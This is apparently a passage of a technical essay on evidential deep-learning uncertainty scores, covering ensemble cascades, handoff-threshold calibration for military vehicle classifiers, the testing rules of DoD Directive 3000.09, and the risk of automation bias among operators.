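A system could use a score that takes little computation to select which frames to run through a full ensemble. In *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, Xia (2023) runs additional ensemble members only when the first score falls near the threshold for accepting or rejecting an input, because their outputs are most likely to change the decision there. On ImageNet-scale data, this gave better uncertainty estimates than switching to a larger single network with the same average computation.

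Average computing time can be misleading for a system with deadlines. In the depth example, one pass leaves 6.3 ms free in each frame and the other four ensemble members need 112 ms, so the full ensemble could run on at most 5.6% of frames, even if nothing else needed the time. Each of those frames would also keep the processor busy while four more arrived. Doubtful frames also tend to occur close together. When a drone flies into fog, nearly every frame may be doubtful, and the system would run out of time when the ensemble was most needed.

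The ensemble also can't correct an error on a frame it never receives. Suppose 100 frames show unfamiliar objects. Using the first score, the system rejects 50, sends 30 to the ensemble and accepts 20 as high-confidence. Even a perfect ensemble would leave those 20 errors in place.

*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) describes a detector that looks for drones with a colour camera and a thermal camera, combines their evidential outputs, and reports a drone only if the combined uncertainty is below a threshold. The lowest threshold tried was 0.05, but uncertainty never rose above 0.046 on frames where the rule could apply, so the rule never rejected anything. Yet the system detected a drone in about 22% of the validation frames that contained none. If the same rule had decided when to run an ensemble, the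 ensemble would never have run.

The formula for combining the cameras helps to explain the low values:

$$u = \frac{2\,u_1 u_2}{u_1 + u_2}$$

The combined uncertainty is always less than twice the lower of the two cameras' uncertainties. If one camera's uncertainty is 0.02 and the other's is 1 because it detects nothing, the combined uncertainty is only 0.04. Wrong decisions still generally had higher uncertainty scores than right ones, with an AUROC of 89 on the test data, so a much lower threshold might have been useful.

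A developer can estimate how many errors the first score misses by also running the ensemble on a random sample of the frames that pass the first check. Sampling 1% of frames would add about 1.1 ms per frame on average in the depth example. This check would not reveal mistakes that all the ensemble's members share.

Another option is to spread the ensemble over time, which avoids using a score to select frames. Sudhakar and colleagues combined their check across video frames with an ensemble by running a different member on each frame. With ten members, this took 66 millijoules of extra energy per image instead of 1,857, and calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.12. The device still has to store all ten networks, and the comparison takes 24 ms on two processor cores. The method also assumes that the scene is static and the camera's position is known, so a moving vehicle could look like a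 disagreement between the networks.

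## What a military system can rest on the score

Military interest in evidential networks goes back to the 2018 paper, which US Army researcher Lance Kaplan co-wrote with Sensoy. Kaplan also co-wrote a 2020 sequel, *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models*, listed in Sensoy's summer school slides for Turkey's Science Academy (Bilim Akademisi, 2021).

Other researchers have since applied evidential methods to tasks that matter to armies, most of which also have civilian uses. *EVORA* (2023) uses evidential learning to predict which terrain an off-road vehicle can cross. *Uncertainty-aware Semantic Mapping in Off-road Environments with Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (2024) maps such terrain using Dempster-Shafer theory, which subjective logic builds on.

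Work on radar is at an earlier stage. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path and works at night and through cloud. *Cross-Resolution SAR Target Detection Using Structural Hierarchy Adaptation and Reliable Adjacency Alignment* (2025) uses evidential outputs to help a detector adapt to radar images of a different resolution, and describes this application as largely unexplored. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review, lists uncertainty estimates among its directions for future research, with the aim that a recognition system could eventually warn about an unfamiliar target instead of forcing an answer.

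Published work that applies evidential deep learning to sonar is hard to find. The review *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) discusses Bayesian inference and networks that predict their own noise, and one of its examples is a fish detector that outputs an uncertainty estimate.

None of these publications documents a fielded weapon that uses an evidential network, but one could exist without being publicly documented, since the US military discloses little about such systems. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the department's review of autonomous systems.

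### What a designer can claim

Whether an evidential score is good enough for a military system depends on what the designer claims for it. The weakest claim is that one image is less familiar than another. The designer can test this with field data by collecting images of known and unknown vehicles with the actual camera, running them through the deployed version of the network, and computing the AUROC. The number of unknown vehicles limits the precision. An AUROC of 80 has a standard error of roughly 3 points with 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar images, and about 6 points with only 20 unfamiliar images. These figures assume that the images are independent, and consecutive frames of one parked truck are far from independent.

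A much stronger claim is that the system is 95% sure it knows what it is looking at. A vacuity of 0.05 can be read this way because beliefs and vacuity sum to one, so the class beliefs add up to 95%. But the usual losses don't tie that 95% to how often anything happens. A class probability of 95% is different because a tester can gather the images that received it and count how many were classified correctly. A tester can also find that 98% of images with vacuity below 0.05 were classified correctly in a trial. That result is useful, but the 98% comes from the trial rather than the vacuity score, and the same vacuity might go with 80% accuracy in another network or another season.

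The claim that the score will rise for a new decoy or a sensor fault needs a separate demonstration for each decoy and each fault. Decoys are a hard case because their makers copy the features that identify the real thing. If vacuity rises mainly when learned features are missing, a good inflatable tank may produce the same low vacuity as a real one. Some sensor faults are even harder to catch. If a camera freezes and keeps sending its last good frame, vacuity stays as low as it was for that frame. No score computed from a single image can detect this fault, but comparing consecutive frames would.

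The number of trials needed for such a demonstration can be calculated. If the alarm misses a decoy 5% of the time, the chance that it catches the decoy in all of n independent trials is 0.95 to the power n, which falls below 5% at n = 59. So 59 trials without a miss are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the alarm misses fewer than one in twenty. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a hundred takes 299, and showing that it catches at least 80% takes 14. Each result covers one type of decoy, seen by one sensor under the conditions of the trial.

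### Working the handoff threshold

A designer might set the handoff threshold for a ten-class vehicle classifier at a vacuity of 0.05 because that sounds strict. With ten classes, this threshold corresponds to 190 units of evidence, so the system refers every image with less evidence to a human.

The table applies the rule to ideal networks whose penalty covers the whole Dirichlet distribution. It uses the vacuity formula that follows from Shen and colleagues' theorem. The last column shows what share of its evidence a normally familiar image would have to lose, through fog or an odd viewing angle, before the system referred it.

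| λ | Evidence for a familiar image | Vacuity | Familiar images referred | Loss of evidence before referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.091 | All | None |
| 0.005 | 200 | 0.048 | None | 5% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0099 | None | 81% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.0010 | None | 98% |

All four networks would rank truck first for a clear picture of a truck, and an accuracy test might not distinguish them. But the network trained at λ = 0.01 refers every familiar image to a human. The one trained at λ = 0.001 refers none of them and also accepts images that have lost four fifths of their evidence.

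The number of classes also affects whether the network refers an image. At λ = 0.005, a ten-class network has a vacuity of 0.048 on familiar images and refers none of them. Adding one vehicle type raises the vacuity to 0.052, so the network refers all of them.

Real networks don't switch so sharply, because they fall short of the ideal and their scores on familiar images are spread out. Changing λ would raise or lower their referral rate instead of flipping it between nothing and everything. The 2018 classifier doesn't follow the formula, which makes a threshold chosen in advance even harder to justify. The two-camera drone detector described in the previous section is a real example of the error, since its rule never rejected anything.

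A sounder method starts from the number of referrals that operators can handle. If they can review 5% of the images of known vehicles, the designer runs 1,000 such images from the field through the network, sorts them by vacuity, and sets the threshold between the 50th and 51st highest scores. This adjusts the threshold to the scale of each network's scores, so it might be 0.11 for one network and 0.013 for another. The designer then measures how many unfamiliar objects and wrong answers the threshold catches on images not used to set it.

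A threshold set this way belongs to one trained version of the network. Retraining on new images voids it, and so might retraining on the same images with different random starting weights. So does a change to any of the following:

- the weight λ, or the schedule by which it rises during training
- the number of classes
- the activation function that turns logits into evidence
- the epoch at which training stops
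- the numerical precision of the deployed network.

A developer should record all of these, along with the threshold and the images used to set it. λ needs particular control because it looks like an ordinary tuning parameter. An engineer who lowers it to improve the detection of unfamiliar images, as the experiments of Shen and colleagues would encourage, can disable the handoff without changing its code. The developer would catch this by running a fixed set of familiar and unfamiliar field images after every change and comparing the referral rates with the previous version's.

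### Testing rules

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, known as Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 25 January 2023. According to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, so a newer version may supersede the 2023 text, and anyone certifying a system needs to check which applies.

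The 2023 directive doesn't require an uncertainty score, but several of its provisions affect a system that uses one. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended, it must terminate the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. A handoff threshold on the score is one way to trigger the request for input. The directive requires the whole system to work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", so the designer would have to show that the trigger does too, and a good AUROC on images of house numbers and clothing would fall far short of showing that.

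After initial operational testing, any further change must be tested to ensure that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. The threshold that determines when a weapon refers a decision to a person seems a clear example of such a feature, and a new λ is a change. The directive also requires a new review by senior officials if a modified weapon's algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so much that the original approval no longer covers them. A program could misjudge this in good faith, because lowering λ from 0.01 to 0.001 changes one number in a training script and leaves the deployed code unchanged, which hardly looks like a substantial difference. It would be safer to judge the change by its effect on referral rates than by the size of the edit.

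Testers must also confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so that the military can respond to new targets and correct bad behavior. Each reprogramming invalidates the threshold, so this requirement is compatible with the earlier one only if the threshold can be reset quickly. That means keeping a labelled set of field images ready and automating the comparison. If the new data come from a new theatre, the old images may no longer represent what the camera sees, and somebody has to collect and label new ones first.

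The directive's monitoring requirement suits an evidential score better. Before a system is fielded, officials must verify that monitoring is in place to detect changes in the operating environment, the data inputs and how people use the system. A fleet of drones could report the share of images above the threshold each day. If that share rose from 5% to 20% after the first snowfall, something about the images would have changed, even if it were unclear what the vacuity of any single image meant. This use relies only on comparisons within one trained version. It also averages over thousands of images, so it can work even when the score is a poor guide to individual ones. A steady share would be only weak evidence that nothing had changed, because some changes leave vacuity low.

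The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so a surveillance drone that labels vehicles may not need this testing, even if an operator later acts on its labels. A weapon that only engages targets selected by an operator counts as semi-autonomous and needs the testing but not the senior review. In urgent cases the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver provision doesn't cover the testing.

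Congress may add to the rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense bill that a Senate committee finished on 10 June 2026. The bill would require adequate monitoring data for the people controlling a system, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. For an evidential network, a useful record would include the vacuity, the threshold and the trained version behind each decision. Without the version, an investigator couldn't tell whether a vacuity of 0.04 was high or low for that network. The bill would also have the Pentagon's operational test office check that these systems work against adaptive adversaries, but the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two thirds. Such a cut would make it harder to test each decoy and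 sensor fault separately.

### Human judgment, and whether anyone is there to receive the image

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that this phrase has no agreed definition, and that US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. The UK standard, "appropriate human oversight", is similarly open. The Cove, an Australian Army website, attributes that wording to version 1.1 of the UK's Joint Service Publication 936, dated 13 November 2024. No vacuity threshold value can satisfy either standard by itself. The threshold contributes to human judgment only if a person receives the image with enough time and information to decide.

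The system may not have a human operator. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official says a human operator has always been in the loop under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. But the directive's text is looser, since it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and sets out how officials may approve one.

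Jamming can also cut the link. Just Security describes the V2U, a Russian munition that Ukrainian intelligence says can find and attack targets where jamming blocks radio control. If a munition with a handoff threshold loses its link, it can't refer the decision to an operator, and the only cautious response to a high score is to call off the attack. A threshold that would have referred 5% of familiar images now causes the munition to abandon 5% of valid attacks, plus any others that smoke and dust push over the threshold. A commander may accept that, but abandoning attacks is different from giving an operator a few more images to check, and the threshold should be set accordingly. The directive states that minimizing failures does not mean never engaging targets.

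### Whether to field it

The argument for using the score is that a weak alarm may be better than none. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 images of known vehicles and 50 of objects the network has never seen, and the threshold refers 5% of the familiar images and 40% of the unfamiliar ones to operators. That 40% is about what an AUROC of 84 implies at a 5% referral rate for familiar images, if both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. Operators then review 70 images and find 20 unfamiliar objects. The other 30 get a wrong label, as all 50 would without the alarm. On hardware with time for only a single pass, finding 20 unfamiliar objects by reviewing 70 images could be worthwhile.

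The ratio of false alarms to detections gets worse when unfamiliar objects are rare. With five in the batch instead of 50, operators would still check 50 familiar images but find only two unfamiliar objects. The alarm also has to outperform an ordinary classifier's energy score on the same images to justify using the evidential network.

The argument against is that operators may rely too heavily on the score, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A number labelled "uncertainty" looks like a measurement of how reliable the machine's output is, and operators may take an image without a warning as cleared. Suppose that, before the score was introduced, operators looked at all 1,050 images and spotted 80% of the 50 unfamiliar objects, missing ten. With the score, they recognize all 20 flagged objects, but 30 remain among the unflagged images. They have to spot at least two thirds of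 those to miss no more than ten. If they relax and catch only half, they miss 15, five more than without the score.

The case for fielding the score is strongest where nobody would otherwise look, such as surveillance footage that no analyst has time to watch, because there is no human reviewer who could become less attentive. The case is weakest where a person already examines every target before a strike, because a small loss of vigilance can cancel the benefit of the alarm.

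Friendly fire would do far more harm than most other mistakes. In a June 2026 letter, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how its updated directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents. An evidential network may confidently label an allied vehicle as something else if that vehicle was missing from its training data, so low vacuity should never count as evidence that a vehicle is hostile.

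Better labelling might reduce the danger. The directive requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, and "uncertainty: 5%" doesn't meet that requirement, since even the designer can't say what the 5% refers to. A display could instead state that an image is less familiar than 99% of those in the field trial, which is true and easy to understand. The directive also requires training in a system's limitations, and that training could include images that the network got badly wrong at low vacuity.

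A trial can measure whether any of this keeps operators alert. The military could give trained operators the same mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, show the score to half the operators, and count the unfamiliar objects each group misses.
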